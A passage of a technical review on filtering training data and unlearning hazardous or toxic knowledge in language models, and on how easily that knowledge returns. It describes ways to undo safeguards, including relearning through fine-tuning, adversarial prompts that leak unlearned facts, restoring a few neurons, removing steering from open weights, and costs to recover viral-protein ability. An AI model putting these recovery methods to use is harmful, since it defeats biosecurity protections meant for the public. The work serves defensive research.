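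The researchers measured toxic output on 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. To measure recognition of toxicity, they trained a simple linear classifier to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using only the model's internal activations. The classifier tests whether the network represents the difference, but not whether the model would use it when asked to moderate a forum.

The original OLMo model, which had seen none of the Reddit text, wrote the least abuse but was the worst at recognizing it. Training on the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so any improvement had to come from the toxic text. Ordinary training on that text improved recognition but also made the model write much more abuse. Masking and the unlikelihood penalty both improved recognition further without increasing toxic output as much, and they kept this advantage after instruction tuning.

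The penalized model predicted harmless Reddit text less well than the models trained with deletion or masking. Perplexity on that text was 18.78 for the original model, 17.19 with deletion, 17.14 with masking and 17.91 with the penalty. The penalized model still did better than the original, which had no Reddit training, but its improvement was just over half as large as masking's. On text from OLMo's usual corpus, the new models performed almost identically. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty shifted the model away from Reddit's style in general, including the style of harmless posts.

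Shorter runs used between 20 million and 320 million tokens of toxic Reddit text. With masking, recognition kept improving as the amount grew, and toxic output rose only a little. The penalty worked about as well as masking with small amounts of toxic text but less well with large ones. Each run used only one random seed, so small differences between them mean little.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether a model can learn facts about people without learning to name them. The names stood in for copyrighted text, which a developer may want a model to know about without reproducing. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on TOFU's answers about invented authors, either masking or penalizing the authors' names, then asked the model TOFU's questions and had GPT-4o grade the replies.

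| Training | Replies containing an author's name | Fully correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Names penalized | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The original model often copied the name from the question. The models trained with masking or the penalty wrote "she" or "he" instead, or left out the subject, and still gave many of the right facts. Masking worked nearly as well as the penalty, which is surprising because it never directly discourages names. This is probably because every token that counted toward the loss was something other than a name, so the model learned to continue with other words. This indirect pressure would probably be weaker in ordinary pretraining, where harmful and harmless text share much of their vocabulary.

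### How mistakes affect each method

All three studies suggest that false alarms do more harm under a penalty than under deletion or masking. If a filter wrongly deletes a harmless sentence, the model loses one example and can usually learn the same thing from others. Masking has an even smaller effect, because the model can still use the sentence as context. A penalty trains the model against the sentence, and ordinary examples have to reverse that effect before the model can learn anything from them. This fits the large side effects of Korbak and colleagues' strict threshold, the jump in perplexity when Coalson and colleagues penalized slightly more tokens, and Wang and colleagues' trouble with possibly toxic sentences.

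Missed examples probably matter more for deletion than for a penalty. With deletion, the model learns from every toxic sentence that passes the filter, and nothing in training counteracts this. A penalty on the sentences the classifier catches also lowers the probability of similar ones it missed, because the model uses the same weights for both. A developer should therefore set a fairly low classifier threshold for deletion and a high one for a penalty.

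In both studies that tested masking on toxic language, it reduced toxic output relative to ordinary training without hurting fluency, so it looks like a good compromise there. But masking leaves the bad tokens in the context, where they can still do harm. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) replaced some tokens in the training text with wrong but predictable ones. Masking the loss on the wrong tokens repaired none of the damage, since the model still relied on them to predict later tokens. Keeping the loss but flagging each wrong token as unreliable repaired about 40%. Because the replacements were errors rather than insults, the result may matter more for false or corrupted text than for abuse.

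The studies disagree about when to intervene. Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training worked better throughout pretraining than in a later stage. On personal information, where lower scores are better, the model scored 0.0013 when they used it from the start and 0.0018 when they used it only for the second half. Coalson and colleagues applied their penalty to finished models for up to 800 million more tokens, and the share of toxic prompts fell by a factor of 4 to 8. That is close to the 7- to 10-fold reduction from penalizing throughout pretraining, and the late penalty raised perplexity by at most 0.5%. A late penalty may do less damage because the network has already learned to predict ordinary text. Neither result shows which approach is harder for an attacker to undo.

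### Why some toxic text may help

A developer might want to add toxic text if models need it to recognize abuse. Li and colleagues tested this by training versions of OLMo-1B on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web corpus, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so any harm could not come from having less of it. As the share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25%, the models got steadily better at detecting toxicity. Their general knowledge improved slightly with moderate amounts of 4chan text.

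As the share of toxic text in the training data rose to 20%, the models also wrote more abuse, but it became easier to suppress. Li and colleagues suppressed it with steering, which finds directions in the network's activations that correspond to toxicity and shifts the activations away from them as the model writes. Stronger steering removes more abuse but makes the model worse at ordinary text, so the fairest comparison is between models with a similar loss on ordinary text.

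| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |

With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the clean model with medium steering, and it predicted ordinary text better. The 4chan model was also less toxic than the clean model after DPO, with toxicity scores of 13.0 and 29.7 respectively on RealToxicityPrompts.

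Li and colleagues explain this by the way networks store concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. If a concept is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, and pushing against it then disturbs those concepts too. In a toy network with four dimensions and 12 patterns to represent, adding examples of a rare pattern reduced its overlap with the others. In OLMo, training on 4chan text made toxicity easier to read from the activations, as this explanation predicts.

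The benefit peaked when about 10% of the text came from 4chan, and the best share may differ for larger models. The approach also relies on the developer controlling how people use the model. Anyone with the weights can turn the steering off, and without it the model is more toxic than one trained on clean text. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that masking the loss on the toxic text might avoid some of this risk.

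Rathi and Radford found that how much a model needs examples depends on what it has to distinguish. Their models trained without medical text could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but they struggled to tell one kind of medical text from another. Recognizing abuse is more like the second task, because abuse mostly uses familiar words.

These findings don't justify keeping instructions for making weapons in the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that bad data can lead to good models only for tendencies that don't require precise knowledge, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. They expect deletion to be the more robust safeguard for dangerous scientific knowledge, because a model needs specific facts to use it.

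## Damage to nearby knowledge

How much a penalty on weapons biology harms ordinary biology depends on how much the model uses the same weights for both subjects.

### Overlapping gradients

Take one harmful document and one that the developer wants to keep, and let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of their losses. A gradient-ascent step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta g_f$ to the weights. If the step is small, the loss on the retained document changes by about

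$$\Delta L_r \approx \eta\, g_f\cdot g_r .$$

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the product is positive, the step also makes the retained document less probable, and if it is near zero, the step hardly affects that document. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to predict the side effects of unlearning.

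Suppose a network has only two weights, where the first matters for all biology and the second only for handling dangerous pathogens. The table shows how three treatments of the harmful document change the loss on each text, using invented gradients and a step size of 0.01.

| Text | Gradient | Ordinary training | Deletion | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful document | (3, 4) | -0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
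| Biology lesson | (4, 0) | -0.12 | 0 | +0.12 |
| History essay | (0.5, 0) | -0.015 | 0 | +0.015 |

For the biology lesson, the inner product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 0, or 12, so gradient ascent raises its loss by 0.12. The history essay's loss depends very little on the first weight, so it rises by only an eighth as much.

The inner product also measures how much the model misses when the harmful document is deleted. Ordinary training on that document would have taught the model some general biology and lowered the lesson's loss by 0.12. Deletion gives up that improvement but leaves the weights unchanged, while gradient ascent moves them in a direction that raises the lesson's loss.

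A long run of gradient ascent does more harm than its first step would suggest, because the updates get larger as the harmful text becomes less probable. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, tracked the inner products over about 60 steps while Llama-2-7B unlearned 5% of TOFU's invented authors. The harm to retained answers was about as large as the effect on the forgotten ones and followed the same course. It was greatest in the network's early layers, which the paper associates with general knowledge.

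### Where the damage falls

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove a related result for linear regression with one forgotten example. Compared with retraining, gradient ascent adds squared error on each retained example. This added error grows with the square of the example's overlap with the forgotten one, so doubling the overlap quadruples the error. They found a similar pattern in an image classifier that had to forget the digit 9, where the digits it represented most similarly to a 9 lost the most accuracy.

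Language models also show this pattern. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and made models unlearn 50 passages at a time. When they applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the target passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on other topics. The extra damage to same-topic passages showed up mostly in the model's predictions of wording rather than in its answers to a multiple-choice quiz, where accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the target passages, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics.

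Facts about similar subjects don't always have similar gradients. Kim and colleagues had a model unlearn some facts about 20 TOFU authors. After 60 steps of gradient ascent, the average probability of the correct answer had fallen from about 0.99 to 0.31 for the target facts and to 0.62 for other facts about the same authors. It had fallen almost as far, to 0.66, for facts about different invented authors, perhaps because all TOFU answers have a similar style. Answers about real authors were damaged much less.

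The damage was worse when the developer's list included facts the model had never learned. Adding such facts to the penalty barely improved forgetting, and the target answers ended with a probability of 0.29 instead of 0.31. But the probability of correct answers about other invented authors fell to 0.41 instead of 0.66. Kim and colleagues found that gradients from the unknown facts overlapped far more with those from retained answers than gradients from known facts did. Gradient ascent would also have pushed hard on the unknown facts from the start because their probability was already low. A developer should therefore check which facts a model knows before penalizing them.

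One remedy is to choose the retained data more carefully. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also finds that performance drops most on the retained examples closest to the target, and its method trains on those examples more often during unlearning. Retained data drawn from random web pages may contain too little biology to protect the model's knowledge of the subject.

### Ordinary words in harmful documents

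Penalizing a whole document also penalizes its grammar. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget where an author was born, and penalizes the sentence "She was born in Lisbon and writes crime novels." Only "Lisbon" reveals the birthplace. But the document's gradient averages the gradients from all its tokens, and those from "was", "in" and "and" overlap with the gradients of almost any English text.

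An unlikelihood loss makes this problem worse at first than gradient ascent does, because it penalizes most heavily the words the model predicts best, and in most sentences many of those are function words such as "the" and "of".

The obvious solution is to penalize only the tokens that carry the unwanted information. Researchers have tried several ways to find them:

- Besides using GPT-4, Zhou and colleagues hide each word and check whether a small model can guess it from the rest of the sentence. A word that the small model guesses correctly counts as ordinary.
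- *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) trains two assistant models on different data and selects tokens on which their predictions differ.
- *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) looks for tokens whose predictions depend most on the target knowledge.
- *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) weights tokens by the model's uncertainty across the whole vocabulary.
- *Learning What to Forget* (2026) learns the selection during unlearning, from the losses on the harmful and retained text.

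Zhou and colleagues compared penalties on whole answers with penalties on selected words, using Llama-2-7B and the 5% TOFU task. Higher is better for both scores. The last two rows show their own logit-based method.

| Method | Forget quality, whole answer | Utility, whole answer | Forget quality, selected words | Utility, selected words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
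| Gradient ascent + retained data | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| NPO | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| NPO + retained data | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | – | – | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| The same + retained data | – | – | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The retrained model had a forget quality of 1 and a utility of 0.76. Selecting words restored most of the utility that gradient ascent had removed, although the resulting model still didn't behave like the retrained one. The benefit was much less reliable on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, where selection left gradient ascent's utility at 0.01 and cut NPO's forget quality from 0.63 to 0.02.

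Selection also performed worse on the longer texts in MUSE. With retained data, Zhou and colleagues' method scored 54.7 on the news it was supposed to forget, closer to the original model's 63.7 than to the retrained model's 31.7. On the Harry Potter books, it scored 40.2 on retained knowledge, compared with 52.7 for SimNPO with retained data and 69.0 for retraining. The books were too long for GPT-4, so the researchers relied on the small word-guessing model. They also doubt that the approach suits WMDP, because hazardous knowledge is spread across the wording of many texts and is rarely limited to a few identifiable words.

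A developer can adjust the strength of the penalty for each token instead of choosing which words to penalize. Wang, Zhou and colleagues applied NPO's weight to each token separately rather than to the whole answer. On the 5% TOFU task with Llama-2-7B and a KL term, a score for how firmly the model stored the answers it was meant to keep rose from 0.17 to 0.50, while the score for the answers it was meant to forget fell from 0.08 to 0.02. However, *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* objects that weights based only on the model's confidence ignore what a word means.

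### Removing the overlap

Another approach changes the direction of the step. Gradient surgery, a technique from training models on several tasks at once, subtracts the part of the harmful gradient that lies along the retained one:

$$\bar g_f = g_f - \frac{g_r\cdot g_f}{g_r\cdot g_r}\,g_r .$$

In the two-weight example, this turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). An ascent step in the new direction leaves the biology lesson's loss unchanged and raises the harmful document's loss by 0.16 instead of 0.25.

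The protection covers only the gradient the developer used. A second biology lesson with a gradient of (1, 3) would still lose 0.12, compared with 0.15 without surgery. Developers normally use the average gradient over a batch of retained text, which can hide large differences between individual documents. The formula is also accurate only for small steps.

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, found that this version of gradient surgery could still destroy a model's other abilities unless they tuned the step size carefully. Their method instead trains on the retained data and adds a term that pushes the weights toward values where the two gradients are orthogonal, meaning that their inner product is zero. This term changes the network so that later steps conflict less, while surgery corrects only the current step. Each step takes more computation because the term depends on how the gradients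 change, but the method needed far fewer steps than gradient surgery. The experiments covered only image generators that had to forget categories such as one digit or faces with glasses, not language models.

Orthogonal steps become weak when the target and retained domains are very similar. If the cosine of the angle between the gradients is $c$, surgery leaves a fraction $1-c^2$ of the original effect on the harmful document. That is 64% in the example, where $c = 0.6$, but only 19% when $c = 0.9$. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) found that the gradients in an image classifier were not closely aligned for most of the run. That is encouraging, but weapons biology and ordinary microbiology may overlap far more than two categories of photograph. Barez and colleagues consider this kind of entanglement one reason developers can't easily predict the side effects of removing dual-use knowledge.

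Researchers have begun to use projections in language models too, though for a slightly different purpose. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) studies a model that receives one deletion request after another. The method uses projections to keep each new request from disturbing the results of earlier ones, and an ordinary retained-data loss to protect retained knowledge.

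### Facts found in both kinds of document

A harmful document usually contains facts that also appear in harmless ones. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a test for this case, *DUSK*, modeled on TOFU. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles. All five describe the same 60 professors, and each also describes 12 who appear nowhere else. The model has to forget what only the first document contains while keeping the shared facts.

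The table shows scores out of 100 for Llama-3-8B. General ability is an average over six standard tests.

| Method | Facts only in the target | Shared facts | Facts only in retained documents | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained model | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent + retained data | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
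| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |

Retraining without the target document, which is equivalent to deleting it beforehand, lowered the score on the shared facts by only 0.3 points because the model could learn them from the other four documents. Gradient ascent lowered that score by almost 48 points but reduced general ability by only about 3, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed most of the damage.

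The newer methods preserved more shared knowledge but also forgot less. Jeung and colleagues stopped each run after the first pass in which the score on facts found only in retained documents fell below 70. The table therefore compares the methods after each had done at least a set amount of damage. A gentler run would have scored better on retained facts and worse on forgetting. None of the methods came close to the retrained model on both retention and forgetting.

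### Harmless questions near the target

A model can also do well on an ordinary test but fail the same kind of question when the prompt mentions the target domain. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that had unlearned the biology and cybersecurity material in WMDP. They inserted target-related content into harmless MMLU questions or put a WMDP question in front, without changing the correct answers. These are the accuracies for Zephyr-7B, in percent, where guessing would give about 25.

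| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU with inserted content | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 27.0 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
| Gradient ascent + retained data | 27.6 | 50.8 | 47.3 | 27.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |

RMU removes most of the weapons knowledge and lowers the model's MMLU score by less than two points, but the model does little better than guessing on a question that follows a WMDP question. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green. When the researchers added a preface about a biosecurity review to the same question, it answered "This is a saaaa".

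Later layers may not be able to use the random activations that RMU produces for target text, and a harmless prompt that contains some target-related words can trigger the same disruption. RA² instead pulls the activations for target text toward nearby activations from retained text, which later layers can already handle. When Ling and colleagues reversed this pull, WMDP biology and MMLU scores hardly changed, but accuracy after a WMDP question fell from 43% to 24%. This is good evidence that the direction of the change causes the problem, since an equally strong pull in the original direction did much less damage.

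RA² still lost about a quarter of the original model's accuracy after WMDP questions. It also had no clear advantage on MUSE's Harry Potter task, where it scored 55.4 on retained knowledge, compared with 56.8 for a version of RMU with adversarial training and 69.1 for retraining.

Few people ask about chlorophyll straight after a question about weapons, so the effect on everyday use is smaller than the figures in the last column. But a biosafety officer or a microbiology student might well mention pathogens in a harmless question, and a developer would want the model to answer.

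### Testing the closest retained domain

Averages hide damage that is confined to a few subjects. If an exam covers 50 subjects equally and a penalty lowers the scores in two biology subjects by 25 points each, the overall score falls by only one point. Barez and colleagues list language modeling, instruction following and world knowledge as the usual checks for side effects, and all three are broad. Even TOFU's utility score, which includes questions about the invented authors that the model is meant to remember, can mislead. In Wang, Zhou and colleagues' tests, NPO with token-by-token weights had the same utility as the original model, 0.63, although the score for stored answers that the model was meant to keep had dropped from 0.83 to 0.50.

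A developer should therefore report a separate score for the closest retained domain, such as ordinary microbiology when the target is weapons biology. Comparing texts can help identify that domain. Before any unlearning, Su and colleagues tried to predict the damage from features of the target and test passages. The strongest predictor was the distance between the two sets in a standard text-embedding space, and other features such as passage length improved the predictions for gradient ascent and NPO. The developer can use these features to rank possible test subjects with little computation, then examine the riskiest ones.

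Questions that test for damage to nearby knowledge should not come from the text used in the retained-data term. Dolgova and Stich studied a related method that trains a classifier on random labels for the forgotten examples and correct labels for the retained ones. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the method can match the retrained model's predictions on every retained training example but still leave errors on new examples nearby, which a test that reused the training examples would miss.

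Testing a distant subject also helps, since an equal drop in biology and history suggests general damage rather than spillover from the target. Where possible, the developer should also compare the results with a model trained without the harmful text, because deletion can remove some nearby knowledge too. If the penalized model scores six points below the original in microbiology and the model trained without the text scores two points below it, the penalty caused four more points of loss than deletion did.

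## How quickly deleted and unlearned knowledge returns

A low score in the target domain is weak evidence of what an open-weight model could do after further training. Researchers therefore fine-tune such models and measure how much training it takes to bring performance in that domain back to a stated level.

### Choosing the finish line

The choice of which loss level counts as recovery can decide which method looks more durable. In an invented example, an unfiltered model has a loss of 2.0 on medical text, a model trained on filtered text has a loss of 3.0, and a model that has undergone post-hoc unlearning has a loss of 6.0. Fine-tuning halves the unlearned model's distance from 2.0 every million tokens, and the filtered model's every five million.

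| Loss that counts as recovered | Cost for the unlearned model | Cost for the filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.0 million tokens | 0 |
| 2.5 | 3.0 million | 5.0 million |
| 2.1 | 5.3 million | 16.6 million |
| 2.01 | 8.6 million | 33.2 million |

If the threshold for recovery is 4.0, the unlearned model looks more durable, because the filtered model is already past that point before any fine-tuning. But at a threshold of 2.01, the filtered model takes almost four times as much fine-tuning to recover as the unlearned model.

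Loss on target text is a sensitive measure, but part of it reflects style. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning how doctors write, without learning much medicine. Exam accuracy is closer to what a developer cares about, but it can miss partial recovery, since an answer changes only when the right option becomes the most likely one. Many studies treat recovery as complete when the model matches the score of an unfiltered model of the same size. This adjusts for the model's general ability, but a weak unfiltered model makes that score easy to match.

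### Hidden and absent knowledge

The leading explanation for differences in how easily knowledge returns is that post-hoc methods mostly hide it, while deleting the data prevents the model from acquiring it. A network works out an answer over many layers, and a penalty can make that answer improbable by changing only a small part of the computation. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post by one of the researchers behind a 2025 paper on the subject, argues that later fine-tuning reconnects the remaining structure because that is easiest. In a model trained on filtered data, fine-tuning has to build that structure.

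A single artificial neuron illustrates the difference. Suppose its output is $\max(0, s+b)$, where the score $s$ is 2 for dangerous text and 0.5 for other text, and the bias $b$ is 0. If a penalty lowers $b$ to -3, the output is zero for both kinds of text, so the neuron appears unable to distinguish them. But the earlier layers still compute $s$, so resetting $b$ alone restores the distinction. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found this kind of partial recovery in a small network. In other versions of the network, resetting the bias did not work because training had also changed the internal representation. The paper does not establish whether language models behave the same way.

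In a November 2026 study, Anthropic looked for hidden knowledge in real language models. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the researchers gave 23 unlearned models the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. When asked to choose A, B, C or D, some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

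After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, the network seemed to compute the correct answer about halfway through its layers and suppress it shortly before the output. Other methods disrupted the network's computation on cybersecurity text, and these produced the lowest exam scores. In several models, the researchers restored a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state, and some correct answers ranked first again. This is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, because restoring so few neurons could hardly teach a model about hacking. In the nine remaining models, more of the knowledge may be gone, or it may only be better hidden.

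Prompts can also bring back unlearned facts without any training. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), summarized in Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), reports an experiment in which researchers made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct unlearn TOFU's invented authors. They then tried eight sets of adversarial prompts on the versions that had done well on standard tests. Several had a forget quality above 0.91, yet 72.8% to 84.3% of their replies leaked information, compared with 87.5% for the model without unlearning. A reply counted as a leak if a language model gave it a leakage score above 0.2, so these rates include partial leaks. A retrained model's rate on the same prompts would show how many of the leaks could be lucky guesses.

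### Recovering facts without teaching them

Fine-tuning a model on the facts it was supposed to forget is a poor test for hidden knowledge, because the model may learn them again. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by training on some of the unlearned facts and testing on others. For example, a developer might make a model unlearn the birth years of 100 unrelated people. An attacker then fine-tunes it on 80 of them and asks about the other 20. Those 20 can't be inferred from the 80, so correct answers must come from information already in the weights. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the work, Roger explains that the fine-tuning should make the model "try" to answer, which helps only if the information is still there.

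For facts learned during pretraining, Deeb and Roger's attack recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. Their results also suggest that unlearning looks more durable when researchers test it on facts the model learned in a separate fine-tuning stage. Models learn TOFU's facts about invented authors this way, so durability results on TOFU may be too optimistic.

*From Dormant to Deleted* shows that unlearned knowledge can return even when the fine-tuning data contains none of the forgotten examples. After an image classifier had unlearned a set of pictures, its accuracy on them was about 50%. Fine-tuning on only the retained pictures raised this to nearly 100%, as it did with a wide variety of unlearning methods. A classifier retrained without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50%. The retained pictures therefore weren't enough to teach the missing ones, so the unlearned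 classifiers must have kept some of what they had learned from the forgotten pictures.

Language models can recover unlearned knowledge in a similar way. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then reproduced it after training on generic descriptions of the characters. Deeb and Roger found that training on subjects such as chemistry could undo the unlearning of business questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* argues that similar sentence structure matters more than a similar subject. If that is right, a customer who fine-tunes a model on harmless text could accidentally restore what it had unlearned.

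Other results on recovery are harder to interpret. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on the forgotten TOFU answers. Models treated with gradient ascent or NPO recovered rapidly. The paper's own method, DareU, resisted recovery better but fell short of retraining. Because the fine-tuning supplied the answers, only the comparison with the retrained model can show whether a model remembered them or learned them again. For this reason, *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues, criticizes tests that introduce substantial new information.

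Accuracy gains after retraining can also be misleading if unlearning had collapsed the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), retraining a Zephyr-7B model damaged by gradient ascent raised its target accuracy by 16.5 points, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26.3% to 54.5%. The paper concludes that retraining had partly repaired a broken model, which could then answer questions of every kind again.

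Unlearning methods applied to a finished model probably differ in how much they remove. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) try to change only what is specific to the target facts. Before each update, they find the patterns of activations and gradients that many texts share and exclude them from the calculation. They report that this makes unlearning more robust, so the weakness of the usual methods may not apply to all of them.

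### RMU compared with deletion

RMU works at one chosen layer of the network. Let $h(x)$ be the activations there when the model reads text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ the original model's. RMU picks a random direction $u$ at the start and minimizes

$$\lVert h(x_{\text{forget}})-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert h(x_{\text{retain}})-h_0(x_{\text{retain}})\rVert^2 ,$$

where $c$ sets the length of the random vector and $\alpha$ the weight of the second term. The first term replaces the activations on target text with a meaningless vector, while the second keeps the activations on retained text as they were. Neither term concerns the layers after the chosen one. Those layers may still be able to turn medical activations into medical answers, in which case fine-tuning only has to restore their usual input.

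To test how easily removed knowledge returns, Rathi and Radford applied RMU to their unfiltered models, using PubMed articles as the text to forget and Project Gutenberg books as the text to retain. They then fine-tuned both the unlearned and the filtered models on PubMed until each matched the original unfiltered model's loss. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached this loss in the fewest steps.

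| Treatment of the 1.8-billion-parameter model | Tokens needed to recover, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document removal | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

Before fine-tuning, the RMU model had a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, so a developer who tested the models only at that stage would have preferred it. During fine-tuning, its loss dropped steeply almost at once, while the filtered models' loss fell gradually, much like the invented models in the first table.

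Document removal was only slightly more durable than RMU, while token removal took almost nine times as many tokens to undo as document removal. This is probably because the document filter missed some medical passages, so the model had already learned some medicine and had less to learn during the attack. The durability of deletion therefore depends on how much of the relevant text the filter catches.

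Larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining compute, to recover the knowledge under every treatment. That share fell fastest with model size for RMU, and Rathi and Radford expect the gap between RMU and filtering to keep widening as models grow.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues tested durability on larger models and on a subject with security implications. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using unfiltered text for one and filtered text for the others.

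The strong filter deleted any document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a final stage that uses more specialized text. A weaker version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage and removed only 5.0% of that stage's documents. The researchers deliberately filtered too much to avoid missing dangerous text, and still found no loss of unrelated abilities.

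O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the WMDP-Bio test, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They built a harder test from 1,076 questions by hiding the list of options and comparing the probability the model gave to each answer separately.

The comparison method was circuit breaking, applied to the unfiltered model after training. It resembles RMU, but it trains small add-on modules to turn the activations on harmful text at right angles to their original direction. A second version added adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to bring out unwanted answers and then trains the model not to give them. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions but slightly worse on the harder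 test, where filtering reduced the models' accuracy to chance.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology papers related to the exam, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the post-hoc baselines. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking, a post-hoc method, quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This second result is more direct evidence that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge, because the Wikipedia text could not have taught the models about pathogens.

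To test how well the filtered models could use information in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so the two methods complement each other, and models with both did best across attacks. But no combination withstood an attack in which the researchers fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, which limits the added danger.

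Researchers also tried to go further than deletion by teaching the model false biology. They had Claude rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and mixed the results into the final stage of training. At best, this slightly slowed relearning. It often raised the filtered models' exam scores, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped them guess.

### Recovery in protein models

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a less reassuring result. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on proteins instead of text. These models learn to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. People use them to design proteins, but the models could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

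The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the sequences. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting others. The gap on viral proteins was larger for larger models.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. They judged a match in two ways, by the loss on hidden amino acids and by how well the model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory measurements. The table shows their compute estimates in dollars, at their assumed price of $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. The costs are ranges because they tested the models only at intervals.

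| Parameters | Cost to recover amino-acid prediction | Cost to recover mutation ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | $1–1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The amino-acid column covers proteins from unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria, which took longest to recover. In the 650-million-parameter model, recovering proteins from pathogens on biosecurity control lists cost only $4 to $6. A developer would probably care most about those proteins, so the headline figure of about $80 may overstate the protection.

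The ability also seems to recover fully. Maiwald and colleagues gave the largest recovered and unfiltered models the same extra training on laboratory measurements. The average correlations between the two models' predictions and new measurements on viral proteins ended within 0.001 of each other. The filtered model that had not relearned viral proteins ended 0.063 below the unfiltered one.

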